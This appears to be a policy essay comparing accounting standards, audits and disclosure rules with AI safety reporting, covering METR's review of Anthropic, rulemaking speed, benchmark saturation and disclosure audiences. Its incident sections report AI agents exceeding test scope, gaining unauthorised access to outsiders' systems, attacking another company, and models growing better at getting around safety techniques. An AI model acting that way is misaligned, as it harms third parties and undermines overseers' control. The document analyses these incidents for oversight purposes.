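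By November, METR had read a private version of the August report that differed from the public one. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. It had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed that mark, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

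Readers of the public report could not have discovered this themselves, and they can't fully check METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is reasonable, but it means the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

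In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued that AI companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. Precision matters as much as openness. A report of $3 million in revenue can be plainly wrong, but a rating of "low" is hard to disprove if nobody has defined where "low" ends and "medium" begins.

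### The expectations gap

Readers tend to take more comfort from an audit than the auditor offers, a difference accountants call the expectations gap. A clean opinion offers only reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, but many readers take it to mean that the company is free of fraud, financially sound, or even a good investment. Yet a company losing money fast can receive a clean opinion, as long as its accounts show the losses.

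In 1993 the accounting scholar Brenda Porter divided the gap between what readers expect of auditors and what auditors do into three parts. The first is expectations that no auditor could meet. The second is work that auditors could reasonably do but their standards don't require. The third is work that the standards require but auditors do badly. Explaining audits to the public helps only with the unreasonable expectations. Closing the rest of the gap requires better standards and better audits.

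AI audits could easily open a wider gap between what auditors check and what readers think they checked. Illinois's auditors will mainly check compliance, but the headline might be that the model passed its safety audit. METR's October review shows how this could happen. Mowshowitz (2026) summarized it in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk was low. A company that quoted only the part about low risk would be accurate but would mislead most of its readers.

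In finance, experience partly narrows the gap, because investors who remember Enron and Wirecard know that auditors can give a clean opinion on fraudulent accounts. Readers of AI safety reports have had no comparable lesson, and each year without a catastrophe will seem to confirm the reports, including any that were wrong.

### Learning from incidents and near misses

Even if catastrophes are rare, people can learn from the smaller, more common failures that point towards them. Since 1976, for example, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for honest mistakes reported promptly.

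AI developers now have near misses of their own to study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Those nine runs are enough to refute any claim that the model reliably stays within its task, though 43 clean runs would have done little to prove it.

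After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic also searched its own records for incidents, covering about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

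These cases did change a disclosure. Anthropic cited recent cyber incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August report in which the company revealed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. In that August report, the company also changed a February risk rating from "very low" to "low", which is about as close as AI has come to a restatement.

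Darth Sahara (2026), in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* on the Russian technology site iXBT, wrote that one internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging for Anthropic's bioweapon filters, and that the company noticed only in April 2026. This would worry an auditor, because investigators have much less to go on when a safeguard and its log fail together than when a company books revenue early and leaves invoices and bank statements behind.

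Current reporting laws would probably have captured little of this. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and so reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk. But a model that breaks into a stranger's computer without hurting anyone may well fall outside the definition, and so may a filter that stays off for 11 months. AISI and Anthropic published most of these details by choice, and a less candid developer could have withheld them. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

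Even a reported incident doesn't settle which claim was wrong. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfigured test environment, not misaligned goals, had caused its cyber incidents. It later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduced, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. By contrast, when a borrower stops paying, a bank may argue about the cause but can't deny for long that the loan has gone bad.

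Common, minor harms are much more like accounting errors. If a developer reports that its model gets 1% of billing questions wrong, a business that uses it for 10,000 such questions a month should find about 100 wrong answers, and would rarely find more than 130 by chance. If it finds 300, it knows within a month that the developer's figure is wrong for its own use. It can complain, ask for a refund or switch to a competitor, and the developer can correct the figure before anyone suffers lasting damage.

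For harms like these, a standard-setter could copy the restatement rule and make developers publish a correction whenever experience contradicts a material claim. Over a few years, readers would learn which developers make reliable forecasts. They would have to be careful about extending that trust to other subjects, since a developer can be right about billing questions for years and still be wrong about biological weapons.

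## Can rules written at accounting's pace keep up with AI?

When a standard-setter learns that a rule has failed, it has to write a better one. FASB does this slowly, partly on purpose, because it follows due process, a series of public steps that lets companies, auditors and investors object before a rule takes effect.

### How FASB writes a rule

Suppose investors complain that companies report long data-centre contracts in ways nobody can compare. If FASB took up the complaint, it would go through roughly these steps, several of which PwC describes in its accounting podcast:

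1. The staff research the problem, and the board votes on whether to add it to the agenda.
2. The board debates possible rules in public meetings. For a large project, it may first publish a discussion paper.
3. The board votes to publish an exposure draft, which is a full proposed rule.
4. Anyone can comment. MyEducator's *Development of Accounting Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual period as 60 days, or longer for a major topic.
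5. The staff summarise the comments, and the board goes back over its decisions in public. It can then finish the rule, publish a new draft or drop the project.
6. At least four of the seven board members must vote for the final rule. Until that written ballot, as FASB (2009) reminded readers of its minutes, every decision is tentative.
7. Companies get time to change their systems before the rule takes effect.

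FASB's chair, Richard Jones, told CFO Dive that most projects probably take one to three years to complete. Its biggest recent projects took far longer:

| Project | Joined the agenda | Drafts | Final rule | First year in force for large public companies | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2002 | 2010, 2011 | May 2014 | 2018 | More than 15 years |
| Leases | July 2006 | 2010, 2013 | February 2016 | 2019 | About 12½ years |
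| Credit losses | 2008 | 2010, 2012 | June 2016 | 2020 | About 12 years |
| Crypto assets | 2022 | 2023 | December 2023 | 2025 | About 2½ years |

FASB's *Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Board Update* (2020) confirms the starting years for the first three. FASB worked on revenue with the international board, which added the project in June 2002, according to IAS Plus' *Revenue recognition*. Their first full draft drew nearly 1,000 comment letters, and Deloitte says the boards then reconsidered almost every aspect of it. After the final rule came out, companies worried they wouldn't be ready in time, so FASB gave them another year, the Journal of Accountancy (2015) reported.

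The leases project responded to an old complaint that companies could rent aircraft or shops for years and keep the debt off their balance sheets. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Leases* (2015), the boards had discussed 230 staff papers at 57 public meetings by the time they published their second full draft. They received 1,729 comment letters over three rounds. The boards also reconsidered the rules for lessors, the companies that rent things out, but essentially kept them. In 2009 nearly everyone who commented on the point wanted the boards to rewrite those rules, but by 2013 most wanted them left alone.

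FASB received more than 3,360 letters on credit losses. It also gave smaller lenders more time, and some were still adopting the rule fifteen years after the project began (FASB, 2023). Lobbying explains part of these delays, but much of the time went to listening to people who would have to use the rules. Munter (2023), then the SEC's chief accountant, warned that when large projects take too long, investors go without useful information.

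FASB also starts some projects late, after a problem has already appeared in practice. In *How does the FASB make decisions?*, Jiang, Wang and Wangerin (2018) studied 211 standards that FASB issued between 1973 and 2014, about five a year. One of FASB's reasons for taking up a project was that companies were already accounting for the same thing in different ways.

FASB has a faster channel for narrow, urgent questions, the Emerging Issues Task Force, which it set up in 1984. Its members, mostly auditors, preparers and investors who serve part-time, try to agree on an answer within the existing rules, and FASB then decides whether to ratify it. In 2009, for example, the task force changed how companies split the revenue from a bundle such as a phone sold with software updates, more than four years before the full revenue standard came out.

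Even the faster route, through FASB's task force, can take more than a year. The task force took up an issue about investments that earn tax credits in 2021, and FASB ratified the answer in January 2023 and issued it that March. FASB has also begun to look for problems earlier. In April 2026 it started a research project on emerging issues, including investment in data infrastructure, according to Deloitte's *FASB Adds New Research Project to Its Agenda* (2026).

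### Thirteen doublings

METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, double about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Four years would be quick for a major accounting standard. If the trend held, the 27-hour horizon would double about 13.3 times in that period, growing roughly 10,000-fold to about 270,000 hours, or 135 years of one person's full-time work.

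That is not a forecast. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in 2025, was seven months, and at that pace the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 116 in four years instead of 10,000. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time moves by less than 10% in every variation. This supports the trend so far, but a 10% error in either direction puts the four-year factor anywhere from about 4,500 to 29,000. Exponential trends also end, and there is no 135-year task on which to test a model.

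The mismatch exists even without the forecast. FASB took about 18 months to write its crypto rule, the fastest of its rules in the table. That is enough time for five doublings at the current pace, a 32-fold increase, or about a sixfold increase at the old pace.

The tests also become outdated quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to show which strong models are better.

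Other tests stop being useful before models reach the maximum score. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. That was 18 months after the release, about as long as FASB spent writing the crypto rule.

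Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test. While scores range from 20% to 70%, the law separates the more capable models from the rest. Once every new model scores 97%, the law treats them all alike, even if one is far more capable than the others.

Measurements become less precise as a test nears saturation. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. She revisited the forecast seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But METR's tasks were nearly exhausted, and the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator could not have determined from this estimate whether a rule that took effect at 24 hours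 applied.

### When business outran the accountants

Rules fail when people start doing something the rule-writers didn't anticipate, and this happens in accounting too. Growth alone doesn't make them fail. The revenue standard, for example, works the same way for a $36 million sale and a $36 billion one.

Interest-rate swaps became common in the 1980s. In a swap on $100 million, one company might agree to pay another a fixed 6% a year and receive whatever the market rate is. Nobody pays anything on the first day, so there was nothing to record under cost-based accounting. If the market rate falls to 4% with five years left, the first company stands to lose $2 million a year, or $10 million before discounting, and its balance sheet might not have shown the loss. FASB began a broad project on financial instruments in 1986, but it did not issue a standard requiring companies to put all such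 derivatives on the balance sheet at fair value until 1998, and it then delayed that standard until 2000. In the meantime, Procter & Gamble lost more than $100 million on swaps in 1994.

Companies got around an accounting rule for leases by designing leases to fall just short of its tests. Under a 1976 standard, a lease counted as debt if it met any of several tests, such as having payments worth at least 90% of the asset's value. Companies therefore wrote leases that came to 89%. FASB's *Leases* (2013) blamed a "sharp bright-line distinction" for making similar deals look different, but the old approach lasted until 2019.

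Bitcoin launched in 2009, but FASB had no specific rule for it until 2023. Companies had to account for it like a trademark, writing it down when the price fell but not back up when it recovered. If the software company had bought $20 million of bitcoin that dropped to $12 million and then rose to $30 million, its books would have shown $12 million. MicroStrategy, a large bitcoin holder, reported $2.2 billion in these write-downs from August 2020, according to Blockworks' *New US accounting standard for crypto to be finalized by year-end*.

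So accountants are used to rules that trail practice by a decade or more, and change alone doesn't make AI unusual. But while FASB spent 12 years writing its revenue standard, companies still had to follow the old rules, auditors still checked the results and customers still paid in cash. Careful investors could add leases back to a company's debts themselves, although according to the IFRS Foundation's paper, the accounts often gave them too little information to do it reliably. AI safety has no older standard to fall back on, so a slow standard-setter would leave developers with no common rule at all.

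New kinds of behaviour also appear faster. A safety standard drafted in 2022 would probably have covered what a chatbot writes. It would have been little help with 700 supposedly isolated agents attacking another company together, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

### What goes out of date, and what doesn't

Parts of a safety standard would age at very different speeds. The lifetimes below are rough guesses:

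| Part of the standard | What makes it go out of date | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Models solve them or see them in training | Months |
| Score that triggers safeguards | The test saturates, or testers learn to get more out of models | A year or so |
| Compute threshold | Developers get the same ability from less computing | A few years |
| Duty to publish the settings, number of attempts and range of scores | New kinds of test need different settings | Many years |
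| Duty to explain what changed since the last model | Very little | Many years |

Accounting offers some support for relying on the durable parts of a standard. FASB and IASB's *Overview of Post-implementation Reviews* (2024), which covers their joint review of the revenue standard, reports that companies and auditors found principles-based rules more adaptable as business changed. FASB can also address details without changing the principle. By 2020 it had answered more than 250 technical questions about the revenue standard and issued four updates to clarify or simplify it.

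A rule can last for decades merely because it is too vague to be wrong. The state laws require developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk. That requirement will never become obsolete, but it lets each developer assess the risk in its own way. A standard-setter can avoid some of this vagueness by being exact about what developers must disclose. For example, the rule "State how many attempts the model had at each task" will still make sense when every current test is obsolete.

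This suggests writing the standard in two layers. The duties would go through full consultation and change rarely, while the tests and trigger scores would sit in an annex that technical staff could revise. FASB's crypto rule shows why the duties should come first. The project moved quickly, according to KPMG's *Digital assets*, because the board decided that its existing guidance on fair value was good enough to measure crypto assets. FASB had spent years on that guidance. An AI standard-setter would have no comparable guidance and would need to develop it before it could make quick additions.

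### Quarterly tests

The most direct remedy is to replace the tests often. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed that a new US standards body update its evaluations "perhaps quarterly to start" and retire saturated ones. Developers would share models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. They would also help write the initial tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret.

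A quarterly schedule fits the pace of the technology, since a quarter is close to METR's doubling time, but it is too short for FASB's kind of consultation. A 60-day comment period would leave about one month to write the tests, revise them and vote. The body couldn't publish secret questions for comment anyway, but it could consult on how it designs tests and then let its staff write the questions.

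Writing the tests may be harder than scheduling them. Google's team threw out nearly half the question families in its exam because they were faulty. AI can't yet take over the work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A body that has to replace every test each quarter will need many skilled people to avoid publishing bad tests.

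Updating the thresholds carries a different risk. Under Hassabis's plan, a model counts as "Frontier-class" if it scores high enough on benchmarks that the body keeps revising as AI improves. Other models are exempt. Suppose a model that can help someone make a pathogen counts as frontier this year. If the body raises the threshold next year because the best models have improved, an equally dangerous model from another company could escape review. The threshold can reasonably rise with the best models if its purpose is to identify the leading developers, but if its purpose is to identify a danger, it should change only when the danger changes.

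### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list the assumptions it depends on, so that it lapses when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They would review big changes when they happen and use automated monitoring for things that can change at any time, such as a model's settings.

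There is less need for financial audit findings to lapse because accounts mainly describe the past. A correct balance sheet for December 31 will still be correct in ten years. People read a safety finding, however, as a claim about the model they are using today. An auditor might find that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, on the assumption that the developer keeps a certain filter on and gives the model no new tools. If the developer then connects the model to a laboratory robot, the finding should lapse, even though it was right about the original system.

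Somebody has to notice that the assumption has failed. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months, any finding that relied on them should have lapsed on the first day, but the company didn't know they were off. The developer would also need a reason to admit the failure. If a lapsed finding forces a company to withdraw a product, the company will press for assumptions so loose that they would almost never fail, but few people will care about a lapse that has no consequences. A middle course would let the developer keep selling the model for a short, fixed period while the auditor checks it again.

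### Certifying the process

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a given day. They argue that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled, so any new body should admit that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence, and its charter should require it to keep revising its methods.

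Rules about a developer's process can stay the same from one model to the next. For example, an auditor could check that a developer tests every new version before release, raises the reasoning effort until the score stops improving, and investigates each alarm within a day. Financial auditors check internal controls in a similar way.

But a company can follow a good process and get a wrong answer. If its virology test doesn't measure whether a novice could make a weapon, running it promptly on every version won't help. Certifying the process is a sensible way to deal with change, but it doesn't replace evidence about the model. A developer with certified procedures and a poor test result should not be allowed to advertise only the certificate.

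### The price of speed

These remedies all save time by cutting back on things that accountants value, the first of which is consultation. The lease boards held more than 200 meetings and events on their 2010 draft, and heard from companies that would have to apply it and investors who would read the results. If the comment period were only a month, the developers' full-time policy staff could reply, but a hospital or a small charity might not hear about the proposal in time.

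Quick rules also tend to be narrow, and people may stretch them. Thomson Reuters (2023) reported that FASB intentionally kept its crypto proposal narrow, leaving out tokens that a company issues itself. FASB had to add two more crypto projects in late 2025, according to KPMG. An older case ended much worse. In 1990 the Emerging Issues Task Force took up a question about leasing, which led to a rule of thumb that a company could keep a separate entity off its balance sheet if outsiders put up at least 3% of the entity's capital. Companies applied the 3% figure far beyond leasing, as Enron did with some of its partnerships, and FASB didn't replace it until 2003.

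The other loss is comparability over time. METR had changed the tasks by November, so nobody can say for sure whether Cotra was right in January or in March, even though METR's November figure of 27 hours looks close to her original guess of 24 for the end of the year.

When FASB changes a rule, it also tells companies how to connect the old figures with the new. Under the crypto standard, a company adjusts its opening balance for the year in one visible step, as BDO's *FASB Issues Accounting Standard for Certain Crypto Assets* explains. An AI developer could connect its results by running the old and new models on the same test, if the old model still works. A standard could require developers to keep it working.

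Frequent changes to a test make it harder to measure the trend in safety. If the test changes every quarter, comparing results a year apart involves four switches. If each switch adds an independent error of about 3 points, the four together add about 6 points, because independent errors combine as √(4 × 3²). A developer that reports a 5-point improvement in safety over the year may therefore not have improved at all.

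## Who would use AI safety disclosures, and what could they do with them?

Accounting standards work partly because readers can act on what companies disclose. An investor who learns that a software company's sales have stalled, for example, can sell the shares that afternoon. A safety standard would also need readers who can act on disclosures, but someone who learns that a new AI model can help people make pathogens has no comparable option.

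### Why accountants write for investors and lenders

According to the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, FASB and the international board decided in 2010 that companies prepare their accounts primarily for existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors, whom they called the primary users. Some commenters on the drafts wanted to include only current shareholders. Others later wanted to add employees, customers, suppliers and regulators. The international board sympathised with these other users, but thought its framework would become too vague to guide anyone without a defined group.

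The boards chose to focus on investors and lenders mainly because these groups need the information most urgently and many of them can't make a company hand it over, and because the boards' job is to serve capital markets. Under the international board's framework, companies don't write their accounts primarily for regulators or the general public, though both may find them useful.

The first reason would also make the public a primary user of safety reports. People who might die in an AI-assisted attack urgently need to know about the risk, and they can't make a developer tell them anything. But accounts are meant to help users decide whether to provide money to the company, and the public has no equivalent decision to make.

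The choice of reader also determines what counts as material. Suppose a manufacturer with $1 billion in profit spends $500,000 cleaning up a solvent leak. That is 0.05% of its profit, so the company can usually leave the leak out of its accounts. But a family that drinks from a well next to the factory would consider the leak the most important thing the company did that year.

American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably consider a fact important, and for uncertain events they weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, point out that AI risk researchers also weigh probability against size. But these researchers count the effect on everyone, while investors count the effect on the company.

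### How disclosure disciplines a company

Suppose the software company's yearly earnings fall from $8 million to $6 million. Analysts cut their forecasts, and the share price drops from $20 to $15. To raise $60 million, the company now has to sell 4 million new shares instead of 3 million, so its existing owners are left with a smaller part of the business. If its bank also charges two percentage points more on a $20 million loan, the company pays an extra $400,000 a year in interest.

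The loan agreement may contain a covenant, a condition the borrower has to keep meeting. If it limits debt to three times earnings, the company could owe up to $24 million last year but only $18 million now, so its $20 million loan breaks the covenant. The bank can then demand repayment, but more often it agrees to wait in return for a fee and stricter terms. If managers had hidden the fall in earnings, people who bought shares at the inflated price could sue.

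Most shareholders never read the accounts. They don't have to, because a few professionals who trade on the figures move the price for everyone.

There is some evidence that disclosure rules can benefit investors. In 1964 Congress extended such rules to many companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. The economists Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found in 2006 that shares in the companies most affected beat comparable shares by roughly 11% to 22% between the time the law was proposed and the time it took effect. They suggested that the law had made managers focus more on shareholders' returns. This isn't evidence that disclosure would make managers focus more on other people's safety.

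### A risk that shareholders can ignore

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. For example, a steelworks and its customer agree on a price, but people living downwind breathe the smoke.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion sells a model that creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic costing $5 trillion. The expected cost is $500 million a year. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so even if lawsuits bankrupted the company, their expected loss would be $100 million a year. A reasonable investor could ignore the risk, because that loss is 0.01% of the company's value and shares in large technology companies often move by more than 1% in a day.

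Now suppose a safeguard would remove the danger for $200 million a year. It would save society $500 million, but shareholders would pay the $200 million and save only $100 million. Managers who told investors everything about the risk might face pressure not to buy the safeguard.

Shareholders' expected loss may be even smaller than this, because victims would have to prove which model had helped the attacker. But a pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose money on nearly all of them in a pandemic. It has a financial reason to want the safeguard, as long as it considers its whole portfolio and has some influence over the developer.

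### Why publishing isn't enough

If the expected cost of $500 million a year were spread evenly over 340 million Americans, each would bear about $1.50. Few people would spend an evening reading a system card to save $1.50, especially since one reader's complaint is unlikely to change anything. A pension fund with a $1 billion stake in the developer would gain $10 million if better analysis raised its return on that stake by one percentage point, so it can afford to hire analysts.

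People exposed to the risk also can't escape it the way an investor can by selling shares. A customer who distrusts a model can cancel a subscription but will still be exposed to what other people do with it, and many of those at risk never had a contract with the developer.

Readers of AI safety disclosures want different things from them. A parent may want to know how a chatbot talks to teenagers, a translator may want to know whether it will take over their work, and a biosecurity researcher may want to know how it answers questions about viruses. Investors disagree too, but nearly all of them care about future cash flows. A safety standard-setter would have to decide whose concerns come first, perhaps with public representatives on its board.

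In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied why some disclosure laws change behaviour and others don't. They found that the laws work only if readers can fit the information into decisions they already make, and the organisation disclosing it notices their response and has a reason to improve. They counted financial reporting as a success, along with Los Angeles County's 1998 rule that restaurants display a hygiene grade, which diners could see when choosing where to eat.

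An influential 2003 study found that restaurant grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, but the result didn't hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the case in 2019 with better data. Diners may still have used the grades, but the evidence that this made them healthier is weak.

Fung, Graham and Weil considered the American government's colour-coded terrorism alerts a failure. People heard that the threat had risen from yellow to orange, but not what they should do differently. A developer's announcement that its risk has risen from "very low" to "low" has the same problem.

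Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argued that mandated disclosure usually fails when it is meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar, complicated decisions. People don't read the documents, or don't understand them, and each new document competes with the others for their attention. Legislators keep requiring more because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. Their argument applies strongly to a 200-page system card written for the general public, but much less to one written for a few hundred specialists.

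### Who could act for everyone else

American mortgage data shows how specialists can make disclosure useful to people who never read it. Lenders have to publish details of the loans they make and refuse, including applicants' race and income. Few borrowers look at these records, but when a bank wanted to merge, community groups could show them to regulators, who had to consider the bank's past lending in poorer areas before approving the deal. Some banks promised billions of dollars in new lending to avoid a challenge.

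The groups had influence because the bank needed permission. Under California's AI law, a developer doesn't need permission to release a model. The attorney general can seek penalties if the developer fails to publish what the law requires or makes a false statement, but a regulator who reads an honest report of a dangerous model has no general power under that law to stop the release. A regulator with that power would be the most important reader of safety disclosures, because it could act on a risk even if the developer would bear none of the loss.

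Insurers have money at stake and can refuse to cover a careless customer. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect the boilers they covered, and AI insurers could likewise ask for test results. This is most promising for harms frequent enough to price. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover the largest ones.

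Large customers can demand evidence before they sign a contract and take their business elsewhere if it doesn't satisfy them. A bank will want to know how often a model makes mistakes or leaks data, and its demands may make the model better for smaller customers too. But the bank has little commercial reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon.

Government agencies are large customers with a duty to the public, so they seem well placed to ask that question, but they may use their buying power for something else. Nolan reports that President Trump said in February he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but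 an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. In this dispute, the government was punishing a developer for having too many restrictions.

Journalists and researchers can find mistakes in disclosures and explain them to people with the power to fine a developer or cancel a large contract. METR did this when it questioned how much Anthropic's research had sped up. They need enough detail to check a claim, and someone to pay them for work that mostly benefits other people.

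### Would investors do the job anyway?

Strauss and colleagues, who work on the AI Disclosures Project, would build AI oversight on the existing system of disclosure to investors. They argue that disclosure rewards well-run companies with cheaper capital and punishes badly run ones. Investors sometimes react to harm suffered by others. The economist James Hamilton found that when the US government first published factories' toxic emissions in 1989, the companies involved lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Investors presumably expected lawsuits, clean-up costs or new rules.

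The project collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings, made by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025, to see what companies already tell investors about AI. American public companies use this form to announce important events, often within four business days. Most of the filings concerned commercial deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. An AI model rated the tone of two-thirds of the readable filings as positive.

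This is decent evidence that investors learn little about AI safety from these filings, but not that companies are hiding incidents, since they may have had none that investors would consider material. An earlier version of the study, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), acknowledged that the team hadn't done a full textual analysis. Sorting by tone doesn't replace one, because a filing about a broken data-centre contract is negative but isn't about safety.

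Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add an AI item to the form, modelled on its 2023 rule for cyberattacks. A company would have to report any AI failure that meaningfully affected its operations, customers, compliance or financial results. That would cover a model that misprices loans, but it might well miss the nine test runs in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations, if Anthropic lost no customers or revenue as a result. The proposal does list "impactful changes to safety guardrails" among possible incidents, so a bioweapon filter that was off for 11 months might count, though the company's lawyers could argue that it hadn't harmed the business.

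The brief also doesn't test whether markets reward safer AI companies. It counts securities class actions over false or misleading statements about AI, which rose from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, with 12 more by autumn 2025. Those suits protect people who traded the shares, so someone hurt by a model has to sue under other laws.

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft from a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, separates two kinds of materiality. Financial materiality concerns what matters to investors and lenders, and impact materiality concerns effects on people, society and the environment. European sustainability rules require companies to report on both, so a reporting standard can be written for readers besides investors. But the draft tells companies to use whichever definition of materiality already applies to them, and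 it creates neither a standard nor a new definition. An American company that reports only to investors could therefore follow the advice and leave out a harm that falls entirely on others.

The draft includes a rough guide to which groups use which reports. "Primary" means that a group uses a report widely, "relevant" means that the group often uses it, and "limited" means that only some members of the group may use it.

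| Report | Investors | Civil society and labour groups | Regulators | Insurers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filings | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Limited |
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary |

These ratings are the organisation's judgement, not survey results, but it rates investors as minor users of incident reports even though it wants better AI disclosure for them. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* describes system cards and incident reports as separate tools for audiences other than investors. In accounting, by contrast, the international board chose one general report because it judged this cheaper than a different one for each kind of reader.

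Anthropic's stock market listing is a good test of the argument, because few companies have warned investors about AI in such detail. The risk section of its October 2026 filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The section mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. A safety researcher would want to know both things, so disclosure for investors can help other readers too.

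But the filing treats these dangers mainly as dangers to the company. One risk it describes is that the company's models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing doesn't count the harm the products could do to everyone else, and proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". He supports this with a register of 103 AI risks that he helped compile. Some of its cases, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, had nothing to do with Anthropic, so the register is a poor checklist for one company's filing. But his objection is sound, because a prospectus is written for people deciding whether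 to buy shares.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the risks described in its prospectus. The shares sold at $83 (Anthropic, 2026) and closed 17% higher on November 19, their first day of trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Buyers may have thought the risks were small, or already known and included in the price. They also had no financial reason to demand a discount for the risk of human extinction, since extinction would make their other investments worthless too.

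The new shareholders also cannot vote for more caution. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, and a separate trust elects most of the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If the founders are deadlocked, their share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of the public shares. Amazon and Google probably know the business better than most investors, but they hold mainly shares without votes.

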